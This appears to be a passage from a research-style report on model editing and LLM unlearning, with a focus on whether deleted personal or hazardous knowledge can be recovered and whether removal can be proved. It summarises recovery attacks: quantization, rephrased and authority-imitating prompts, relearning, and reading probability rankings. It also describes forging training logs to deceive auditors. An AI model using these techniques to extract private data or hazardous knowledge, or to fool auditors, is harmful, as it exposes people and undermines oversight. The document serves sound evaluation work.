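To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the model favor the false answer, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

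ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. For each layer it edits, MEMIT calculates one change for the whole batch:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and R is the difference between their target values and the values W currently gives. C₀ represents the old keys, with a multiplier that sets how much the old associations count. MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new pairs rather than forcing each new pair to fit exactly. It also spreads the change across several layers.

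After 10,000 edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, rated the new object as more likely than the true one in 98.9% of cases. The score for similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. The edits took 7.4 hours, or under three seconds per fact. ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, worked well for 10 edits, began to degrade at 32 and was no better than chance at 10,000.

### Following one edit through

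Suppose the developer has changed the engineer's employer from Volvo to Ericsson. A user may phrase the question differently, such as "Who employs her?" ROME's early scores suggest that the edit will nearly always still work, but they came from an easy test that only measured whether the new answer had become more likely than the old one.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that other editing research had used a different test that was also too lenient. As the model answered, the software fed it the correct earlier tokens and stopped the answer at the correct length. If the right answer was "Ericsson Research", a model that began with "Volvo" would still be given "Ericsson" before it had to produce "Research". Yang and colleagues instead let the models write freely. They edited Llama 2 on questions it had previously got wrong, and six methods averaged 38.5%,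 compared with roughly 96% in earlier work. Often the model gave the right answer and then added repetition or errors. The best result on a newer model, Llama 3 8B, was ROME's 69.1%, which fell to 57.0% for rephrased questions.

ROME and MEMIT each edit a fact in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A user who asks which engineers work at Volvo may therefore still get her name.

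Other facts should also change as a result of the edit. If she works for Ericsson, her employer has its headquarters in Stockholm and no longer in Gothenburg. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains thousands of edits, each with about 19 to 27 test questions on average. Applied to the engineer, the questions would cover:

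- logical consequences, such as who her colleagues are now
- facts about the new object, such as the city where her employer is based
- facts that reach her through something else, such as the employer of the inventor of a device she invented
- other names for her, such as a maiden name
- other correct answers to the same question, such as a second job
- facts that should stay the same, such as her place of birth

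Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand. Even so, average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and a third method was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of edits. Accuracy was at least 86.8% on questions that used alternative names, but much lower on questions about logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. On the latter, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The researchers also examined 200 failures after ROME edits to the first LLaMA model. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. An edit that removes one false statement about the engineer can therefore introduce several new ones.

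Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME.

These are early results on models that are weak by current standards, but newer work has only partly improved on them. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) attributes some of ROME's failures on two-step questions to the new fact emerging too late in the computation for the model to look up anything further about it. Storing the edit in several layers raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, a 96% improvement, so accuracy must have risen from about 16% to about 32%.

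*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated 100 of the RippleEdits edits on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and masked diffusion models, a newer type that fills in blanks across a text and need not write from left to right. The diffusion models did about as well as the other two or better. However, the scores cover only the edits that took hold, which ranged from 18 to 99 depending on the set-up. Names made up of several tokens were particularly difficult, which is a problem for correcting statements about people.

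### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

The case for ROME assumed that an edit works because it changes the place where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If the assumption were right, editing a layer should work best for the facts that causal tracing locates there. But the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when the aim was to erase a fact.

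Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information the model has gathered in other layers. That would fit Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have a backup route. If Hase and colleagues are right, a successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the weights that changed, or that it is gone from the model.

More recent evidence suggests that editing a fact usually doesn't remove the original from the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 with ROME and MEMIT. For each combination of model and method, they used 3,000 edits to train one mask, a list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero. They then applied each mask to edits of facts not used to train it. Zeroing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the matrix made the model prefer its original answer again in 68%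 to 82% of these cases. The mask contained no information about those facts, so the original answers must have survived elsewhere in the model.

Holmov and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 XL, ROME makes the edited layer's signal for the new answer about 35 times as strong as normal. Attention in later layers then concentrates on this signal, while the feed-forward modules continue to process the original fact much as before. The edit thus suppresses the original fact, which would explain why related facts so often fail to change. The researchers had the unedited model to compare with when they trained the mask, so someone who downloads only an edited model may find it harder to reverse the edit.

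### Many edits in a row

A company would receive requests to correct facts over months or years, so the effects of accumulated edits matter. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that successive edits to GPT-J gradually degraded earlier edits and other facts, and eventually made the model collapse. The editing method MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as another method, ROME.

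Editing works no better on newer models. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive ROME edits to each of three models, including Llama 3 8B. The models then answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly and kept at most 2.8% of their answers to unrelated questions. A form of ordinary fine-tuning did best, with an average of 40.5% of the edited questions correct. MEMIT improved when it received all 1,000 facts in one batch, but it still scored below 30%. It scored 98.9% after 10,000 edits on a different test, so measured success depends heavily on the test used.

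An edit that later edits have displaced may also leave traces. In the experiment described earlier from *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used fine-tuning, not ROME, to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 20 invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model by the end answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46% correctly. Recall of an earlier fact depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, while how they had taught the earlier fact itself made no clear difference.

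In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the lost facts typically kept 69% of their gain in log-probability. Because the scale is logarithmic, this is much less than 69% of the gain in probability, but the remaining trace is still substantial. If the teaching had made a sentence stating the fact a million times more likely, the sentence would still be about 14,000 times more likely than before the teaching. In 69% of the wrong answers in these cases, the model included a fact it had learned later, which suggests that newer facts were interfering with older ones.

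O'Neill and colleagues are careful to limit their claims. They measured one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the lost answer. The training also did some general damage. Even with varied examples, the model's score on a set of unrelated tasks fell from 81% to 62%. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's failure to state a fact as proof that the fact is gone.

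### Editing as a way to delete

Some researchers have also used editing to delete a fact rather than replace it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tried this on GPT-J and Llama 2 and then attacked the edited models. They counted an attack as successful if the deleted answer was among 20 candidate answers. This is a reasonable standard for private data, since an attacker can try 20 passwords or harass people at 20 addresses.

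An attacker with the weights can convert the activations at intermediate layers into words, revealing candidate answers from before the final layer. This attack recovered up to 38% of the deleted facts. An attacker without the weights can ask the question in many different ways and collect the answers, an attack that recovered up to 29%. A defence that also edited the intermediate layers cut the first attack's recovery rate from 38% to 2.4%, but it worked less well against attacks it was not designed for. Including rephrased questions in the edit did not stop the rephrasing attack, unless the edit was aggressive enough to damage the model's other knowledge.

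These are also early results on old models, but Holmov and colleagues' findings on newer models suggest the same conclusion. Attempts to recover unlearned knowledge raise similar questions.

### The best case for editing

Editing is most defensible when a developer runs the model on its own servers, has only a few facts to correct and checks the results often. After each edit, the developer can test the model with rephrased, reversed, follow-on and unrelated questions, and undo the edit if the answers are bad. It can also keep an untouched copy of the model and apply all its corrections to that copy in one batch, so that edits don't accumulate. Users of a hosted model cannot inspect the activations or apply a mask, although they can still rephrase their questions. For a handful of corrections, the cost and the damage would probably be acceptable (premise 6). It is uncertain how well this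 would work on the largest commercial models, since most of these experiments edited models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and the largest had 20 billion.

More simply, the same developer can add the correct employer to the prompt whenever someone asks about the engineer. This did better than ROME in Cohen and colleagues' tests and cannot damage the weights, but it needs software to recognise the question first, which an edit does not. An edit may help a company meet a duty to correct personal data, if the law requires only better answers. Premise 3 is the obstacle to meeting a duty to remove the data, because the old fact is probably still in the model. The correction also lasts only as long as that version of the model. If the next version is trained on the same web pages, it may well give Volvo as her employer.

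## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone or hidden

An edited model often still contains the fact that the edit replaced, and the same may be true of a model after unlearning. Premise 3 requires the unlearned information to be gone from the weights, and premise 4 requires it to stay gone. In most experiments since 2024, the information was only hidden and was often easy to recover, although a few recent methods do much better.

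### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

A model's failure to answer is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, so a better test compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set. Researchers give both models the same further training, on the forget set or related material, and measure how fast each score rises. If unlearning removed the information, the two scores should rise at about the same rate. If the unlearned model improves much faster, its weights probably still held some of that information. This is relearning, in which knowledge returns with less data or effort than learning it from scratch would take.

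Here is an invented example. A virology test has 200 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 65%.

| Model | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 27% | 60% |
| Never trained on the forget set | 26% | 31% |

The comparison model's gain of 5 points is what the further training can teach a model that never had the information. The unlearned model gained 33 points, so

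head start = (60 − 27) − (31 − 26) = 28 points.

Unlearning had lowered the score by 38 points, from 65% to 27%. The head start of 28 points equals roughly three quarters of that drop, so that part of the loss was only apparent. With 200 questions, chance could easily produce a head start of five or six points, but it could not plausibly produce one of 28.

If the comparison model had reached 58%, the head start would shrink to one point, which would support premise 3. Premise 4 would still fail, because a little training would teach the material to either model. When something is that easy to learn, even perfect removal gives little protection against a person who has the weights.

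A large head start is strong evidence that information remained, but a small one is weaker evidence that it was removed, because the result covers only the kinds of training and questions that somebody tried.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares how well several unlearned models resist relearning on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The researchers trained the models on the forget set again. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to answer "I don't know" regained the answers quickly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as a model retrained without the forget set.

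Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers mostly use invented facts, as TOFU does, or design the test so that they can predict what a model never trained on the information would do.

### The first results, from 2024

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. Deeb and Roger divide the facts to be unlearned into two groups that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the dates of unrelated events. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on the first and test it on the second. A model that had never learned the second group should gain very little from this retraining, so any large gain must come from information still in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses this design.

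Deeb and Roger's best-known figure, 88%, is easy to misread. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about later work, explains it as a return to 88% of the accuracy before unlearning. A model that first scored 65% would return to about 57%. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, its margin over guessing would then be about 80% of what it was before unlearning.

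In a second early result, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, first released in 2024) found that storing a model's weights at lower precision could restore unlearned knowledge without further training. Companies and hobbyists often do this to fit a model on cheaper hardware. The proposed explanation is that unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can erase small changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.137 to 0.141 and the new format rounds to the nearest 0.05, both values become 0.15.

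Newer measurements confirm the effect but show that it varies widely. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They took the questions that each model no longer answered correctly and measured the share it got right at lower precision. That share was between 78% and 89% for gradient ascent and NPO. It ranged from 18% to 76% for RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. With one other method, the largest model recovered almost none of the answers. A publisher who compresses an unlearned model could therefore undo the unlearning by accident, and should repeat any test on the compressed version.

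### Asking in a different way

Rephrasing a question requires no access to the model's weights. Qian and colleagues wrote indirect questions that depend on an unlearned fact without asking for it. If a model has unlearned that a man was a citizen of France, it may still be able to name the continent his country is in.

They then applied three recovery techniques, including the change of precision, to direct and indirect questions. Indirect questions had a higher recovery rate in 40 of the 54 combinations of model, unlearning method and technique. With RMU on the 8-billion-parameter model, the change of precision recovered 59.2% of the answers to direct questions and 76.3% of the answers to indirect ones. Many of the other differences were only a few percentage points.

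Part of the gap may come from guessing. There are far fewer continents than countries, so "Europe" is a good guess for a man with a French name. Comparison with a never-trained model would show how much guessing contributes, but Qian and colleagues compared the unlearned models only with the originals. Their results are good evidence that a test of only direct questions is too easy, but weaker evidence about how much forgotten knowledge remains.

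In late November 2026, Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst published *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a study that used only prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, a figure that eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) also reports. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that resists recovery.

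*AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Microsoft study that used TOFU to test four unlearning methods that change the weights, including NPO and RMU. Prompts designed to extract the unlearned facts succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, depending on the method. The same prompts succeeded in 87.5% of attempts on a model that had unlearned nothing, so unlearning lowered the success rate by only 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points. Prompts that imitated an authority or a system instruction worked best, succeeding 86.6% of the time on average, while multiple-choice prompts succeeded 45% to 70% of the time.

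In seven other languages, the facts leaked in only 33 of 1,116 attempts, or about 3%. Unlearning may work well across languages, or the model may never have been able to state the invented facts reliably in other languages because it learned them in English. Running the same prompts on the original model would distinguish between these explanations.

For a company that wants to stop a chatbot from giving out someone's details, these results are more worrying than the experiments on weights. They suggest that some methods fail even to suppress information when a user keeps trying. A commercial service could add filters that the test models lacked.

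### The forgotten postcodes

Private details are a clear test case because they have fixed formats and exact answers. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model until it reproduced every detail, then applied five unlearning methods to some of those details.

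After one form of gradient ascent, the model gave nonsense answers to questions about the postcodes it was meant to forget, and the standard score indicated complete forgetting. But for each position in a postcode, the model now usually ranked the correct character as the least likely of the possible letters or digits. By reading the rankings from the bottom, the researchers recovered about 97% of the postcodes.

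The 97% figure counts characters, and the test covered only five people, whose postcodes contain 30 characters in total, so about 29 were recovered. Random guessing would get only about 7% right. Hu and colleagues also trained a comparison model without the forgotten details, and reading its rankings from the bottom recovered no more of the postcodes than its ordinary answers did. The information must therefore have come from the unlearned model's weights.

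Another method trained the model to refuse. The model seemed to have forgotten years of birth, with an error score of 82%, but the error fell to 3% when the researchers allowed only plausible years as answers. NPO resisted recovery better. A wider search of the NPO model's rankings produced postcodes closer to the true ones than the same number of random guesses did. This shows that a trace remained, but not that anyone could identify the correct postcode. Lowering the model's precision alone recovered little, unlike in Qian and colleagues' tests, so a result for general facts may not hold for private details.

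The tests required access to the model's full list of probabilities and knowledge of the answer's format. Ordinary chatbot users don't have that access, so if a hosted model has "forgotten" a person's phone number in this way, the number may be reasonably safe from strangers. But the company could not truthfully tell the person it was gone.

### Harmless training can bring it back

Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then trained it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage, although the descriptions did not contain it. Deeb and Roger found that training on subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of business questions.

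Earlier work had attributed the recovery of unlearned knowledge mainly to shared subject matter. Yoon, Hong and colleagues noticed that those experiments had used more training steps for related texts than for unrelated ones. With equal training, the advantage of related texts largely disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even the meaningless Latin filler "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

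Their own experiment suggests that recovery depends on whether the new training examples resemble the forgotten sentences in form. They made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then trained it on one of two groups of harmless examples and tested whether it could give those authors' full names. The first group covered the same authors but asked about other things, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for full names, but of different authors, and it brought back far more. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first group restored no names, while the second restored them after a few updates.

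This experiment is convincing even without a never-trained model for comparison, because the researchers required the exact full name of an invented person, which a model could hardly guess. Rewording the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning it may be a remedy, since harmless training then restored much less and the model also forgot faster.

This kind of relearning could happen even when a company doesn't intend it. A developer might unlearn a set of customer records and later train the model on new records in the same format. If that training restored the old records, a single test immediately after unlearning would miss it.

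### The methods that look best

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods on four models. TRIAGE measures how much a method changes the model's internal response to three kinds of text: the material to forget, closely related material to keep, and general text. The researchers also briefly trained most of the unlearned models on a small sample of the material to forget. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP, the proxy test for hazardous knowledge. The original model scored 69.8% on the biology questions and 65.7% on general knowledge.

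| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU (a variant) | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

Before relearning, RMU and its variant look best. They brought the biology score close to the 25% expected from guessing and left general knowledge mostly intact. But models treated with these two methods also regained the most after relearning, averaging 27 and 30 percentage points across biology and cybersecurity, compared with 16 for NPO. The model treated with gradient ascent regained nothing only because the method had ruined it.

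This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a model that has lost more points has more to regain. It is more telling that the models treated with RMU, its variant and NPO all ended within about a point of the original biology score, however far their scores had fallen. The experiment had no never-trained model for comparison, so the sample may have taught the models something new, but it is unlikely to have taught each one almost exactly what it had lost.

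Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 by examining individual neurons. As 新智元 reports, they tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Some scored close to 25% when they had to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

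A never-trained model might also rank many of these answers first, because some wrong answers are implausible. The evidence from inside the models is stronger. In several of them, returning a few dozen neurons (out of about 460,000 in one model) to their earlier behaviour put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. The methods that scored best on ordinary tests seemed to work by disrupting the computation whenever the model read text about cybersecurity. Others let the answer form and suppressed it in the last layers. On this evidence, most of the tested methods had hidden the knowledge.

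### Why the changes reverse so easily

Xiao and colleagues propose a general explanation based on a model's activations, which are lists of numbers. Across many texts, activations vary a great deal along a few shared directions, called the dominant components, and only slightly along thousands of others, called the minor components. The researchers measured both in Llama 3.1 8B and found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components. Further training then reverses those changes first, often by more than 90%.

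Using a simplified linear model of training, they derive an approximate formula for how much of the change along one component further training undoes:

share undone ≈ 1 − e^(−c × v × T).

Here v is how much the activations vary along the component, T is the number of training steps, and c is a constant. Suppose c × T is 0.03. For a dominant component with v = 100, training undoes 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, of the change. For a minor component with v = 1, it undoes 1 − e^(−0.03), or 3%.

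Many different texts share the dominant components, so training on one text can undo changes that unlearning made for another. This could explain why facts return after training on other facts, and it fits Yoon, Hong and colleagues' finding that training on sentences of the same form changes the weights in similar directions. But the formula describes activations, and the claim that restoring an activation restores a fact is an inference. The best evidence for that claim comes from changing where unlearning acts.

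### Methods that are harder to reverse

Xiao and colleagues changed existing methods to act mainly on the minor components. Their best version also used an earlier technique that removes the dominant directions from each weight update. On WMDP's biology questions, the original model scored 64.0%. Ordinary RMU lowered the score to 26.7%, but training on other facts from the forget set raised it back to 49.8%. Their best version lowered the score to 22.8%, and retraining raised it to only 26.4%, about what guessing would give. The general knowledge score fell from 65.1% to 64.5%. On cybersecurity questions, the score after retraining was 31.6%, compared with 54.6% for RMU.

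These results challenge the view that unlearning always leaves knowledge within easy reach. Most of the improvement came from combining techniques, since adding the new component alone to plain RMU lowered the cybersecurity score after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The researchers focused on further training and did not test persuasive prompts or lower precision, so a model that resists further training may not resist the other two.

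Another approach is to widen the forget set. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) unlearn a fact together with selected facts from which a model could work it out. They report that this makes forgetting substantially deeper and keeps the model useful. This answers the problem of indirect questions, but it makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. To forget a man's nationality, a model might also have to forget his birthplace or the team he played for, and somebody has to decide which related facts to include.

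The most promising idea in principle is to discard the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) first apply unlearning to a model and then train a new network to imitate its outputs, a process called distillation. The new network starts from random weights, so it can't inherit knowledge that remains in the old weights but never appears in the outputs. They found that the unlearned knowledge was much harder to restore in the new network than in the model it copied.

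Distillation has a weak point because the fresh network learns from the unlearned model's outputs. If it learns from the full list of probabilities, and the unlearned model has pushed a postcode to the bottom of that list, the copy could in principle pick up the same trace. Distillation also means training another network, which is expensive for a large model. It is therefore closer to a cheaper form of retraining than to a quick way of answering one person's request.

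In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether it was reading text it had memorised. After distillation from a teacher that had never memorised the text, the student stopped reciting it, but the probe still scored 0.922 out of 1. In the paper's main tests on a 70-million-parameter model, shuffled labels alone can produce scores as high as 0.929 about one time in twenty. If a similar chance level applies here, 0.922 is weak evidence that distillation left a trace of the text. The student also appears to have memorised the text before distillation, so the experiment does not test distillation into a fresh network.

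### How far small experiments can be trusted

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Most have about 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion. Ataee and Triantafillou's results show that size could matter. On their largest model, Qwen3 32B, ten of the 12 methods did not lower the biology score at all, one lowered it by seven points, and one ruined the model. They stored this model at lower precision to fit their hardware, which may have contributed to these results. The methods might work on large models with different settings, but there is no good reason to assume that the unlearning would be harder to reverse.

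Invented facts may also be a poor guide to real data. Hu and colleagues trained the model on fake postcodes until it made no mistakes, which may leave a stronger trace than a few web pages would. If so, 97% is too high an estimate for real data. But knowledge from a short burst of recent training may be easier to remove than knowledge built up from many sources during the original training.

Models also regained knowledge of virology and cybersecurity from their original training, so the general finding does not depend on invented facts. The exact percentages depend on the data, the method and the size of the model, and applying them to a commercial chatbot would be a mistake. Even a modest recovery rate would be serious for virology knowledge in an open-weight model. For a phone number in a hosted model, the more practical questions are whether unusual prompts reveal it and whether it returns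 after the company's next round of training.

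## How removal could be proved to a regulator or court

Most of the researchers who recovered unlearned facts had the model's weights and knew exactly which facts to look for. A regulator or court usually starts with the company's statement that the facts were removed and access to a chatbot it can test. Premise 5 requires that an outsider be able to check whether removal worked, and how hard that is depends on what the developer claims.

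### Three claims a developer might make

Suppose a company tells a regulator that a woman's phone number is "gone" from its model. It could mean any of three things:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not use the data to train this model | Training records, and a reason to trust them | Signs that the model learned from the data |
| The model cannot produce the number | Many varied attempts that fail | One attempt that succeeds |
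| Nobody can easily make the model produce it again | Failed attempts at recovery, with a stated amount of data and effort | One cheap recovery |

No number of tests can prove that a model cannot do something, because the claim is open-ended. Such a claim can be checked only if it has a stated limit, such as "not in response to these 5,000 prompts" or "not after further training on 1,000 documents". A claim about whether data was used in training concerns the past, and the model's weights are a poor record of that.

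### Why weights cannot prove that data were not used

During training, the software usually averages the updates from a batch of examples, and different batches can give almost the same average. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show how a company could exploit this to avoid retraining:

1. The company takes the log of its original training run, which lists the batch used at each step and the weights that resulted.
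2. It finds every step whose batch included the woman's record.
3. For each of those steps, it draws many other batches at random from the remaining data and computes the update that each would have produced.
4. It writes the closest match into the log in place of the real batch.

The log now describes a training run that never used her record but ends at the same weights, although the company hasn't changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights produced by the forged steps differed from the recorded weights by a distance of about 0.000001. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so an auditor who reruns a log has to tolerate small errors and might accept the forgery.

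If training with or without the data could produce the same weights, neither the weights nor the company's own log can prove whether the data was used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only checkable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm under outside scrutiny.

Later work suggests that forging is harder than this implies. Dixit, Hui and Saab proved in *The Measure of Deception* (2025) that, for several kinds of model, data that can closely imitate a deleted record are extremely rare. A forger would probably need unusual data, which a statistical check of the batches could expose. They also cite an earlier study in which forged batches typically caused larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training does. But the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes forged logs that reliably passed when the auditor tolerated errors of 0.001. A strict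 auditor therefore has a fair chance of catching a forgery, but a normal-looking log still doesn't prove that the record was removed.

Cryptography only partly solves the problem. A company can prove mathematically that it ran a stated computation on stated data, but *zkUnlearner* (2025) points out that the company could first choose a forged batch and then give a valid proof about it. The paper proposes a scheme meant to prevent this. When the company retrains, a simpler safeguard is for the auditor to fix the starting weights and the order of the data beforehand, so that the company cannot pick convenient batches. For a model that already exists, the best substitute is probably a log that the company deposited with a third party before anyone complained.

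### Membership inference

A model's weights can sometimes show that a company used certain data, but they can't prove that it didn't. Membership inference tests estimate whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version checks how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it. Stronger versions train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the model in question resembles.

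Researchers usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. In one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model was trained twice on half as much text. A test that finds no sign of a page is therefore weak evidence that the company left it out, because the test could miss a page that was used only once in training.

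The test can also wrongly indicate that a company kept data it had removed. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned two small models on a set of records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. A sound test should give the retrained models an AUC near 0.5. With records from books, the test gave 0.122 for one and 0.257 for the other, so an auditor would have rejected models that had been correctly retrained. The likely cause was that the deleted records came from books the models had probably seen in their original training, while the comparison records came from books they probably had not. When both sets came from the same pool, the AUC of 0.257 rose to 0.523. Gulati and Wunder recommend checking any such test on a model known to lack the data before using it to judge an unlearning method.

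False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Suppose a company still uses one in every 101 records that it promised to delete. If a test catches 80% of those records and wrongly flags 10% of the others, only about 7% of its flags will be correct.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that for commercial models nobody can even estimate the false alarm rate. That would require knowing how the same model would have behaved without the text. They make an exception for details that somebody chose at random. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit code to each article and later rank all N possible codes by how probable the model finds them. If the model never learned from the real code, then

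P(the real code ranks in the top k) ≤ k / N.

If a model ranks the real code first among a billion possible codes, the probability that it did so by chance is at most one in a billion. The same ranking works fairly well for the woman's phone number because its digits are nearly arbitrary, though it can't show which page the model learned the number from. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept the extraction of long word-for-word passages as proof, which a novelist could use.

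These methods help a claimant more than a developer. If a number ranks near the top, or at the very bottom as the forgotten postcodes did, that is evidence that the model still holds it. Removal would put the number in the middle of the ranking, but suppression could too.

### TOFU's test of "forget quality"

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, the benchmark of invented authors, ask whether an unlearned model behaves like one that never saw the forget set. For each question, they compute a truth ratio:

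R = (average over wrong answers of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)) / P(reworded right answer | question)^(1/length).

The exponent keeps long answers from being penalized for their length. Suppose an author writes historical fiction. If a model gives the reworded right answer an adjusted probability of 0.6 and gives wrong answers, such as romance, an average of 0.3, then R is 0.5. A model trained without any information about the author should favor the right answer less, which would bring its ratio closer to 1.

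The researchers collect these ratios from the unlearned model and from a reference model trained without the forget set. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds D, the largest gap between the two distributions. With n questions put to each model, the p-value is roughly

p ≈ 2 × e^(−n × D²).

This p-value is called the "forget quality". A low value means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the models, so the unlearned model fails the test. Maini and colleagues use the common threshold of 0.05, while some later work requires 0.1.

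In an invented example, 45% of the unlearned model's ratios fall below 0.8, compared with 25% of the reference model's, and no other cut-off shows a bigger gap, so D is 0.2. If the forget set covers 20 authors, with 20 questions each, n is 400 and p is about 0.0000002, so the model clearly fails. If it covers one author, n is 20 and the same gap gives a p of about 0.9, so the model easily passes. With 20 questions, a model fails the 0.1 threshold only if the gap exceeds about 0.39.

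A high p-value can therefore mean either that the models are alike or that the test had too few questions to tell them apart. This is a serious problem for a person who requests deletion, because theirs is the one-author case. A regulator would do better to set the largest difference between the models that it will accept and require enough questions to detect a difference of that size.

Maini and colleagues warn that even a model reduced to gibberish may get a passing score, because it rates right and wrong answers alike, so they also measure whether the model remains useful. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the score depends heavily on whether the test uses the original answers or reworded ones.

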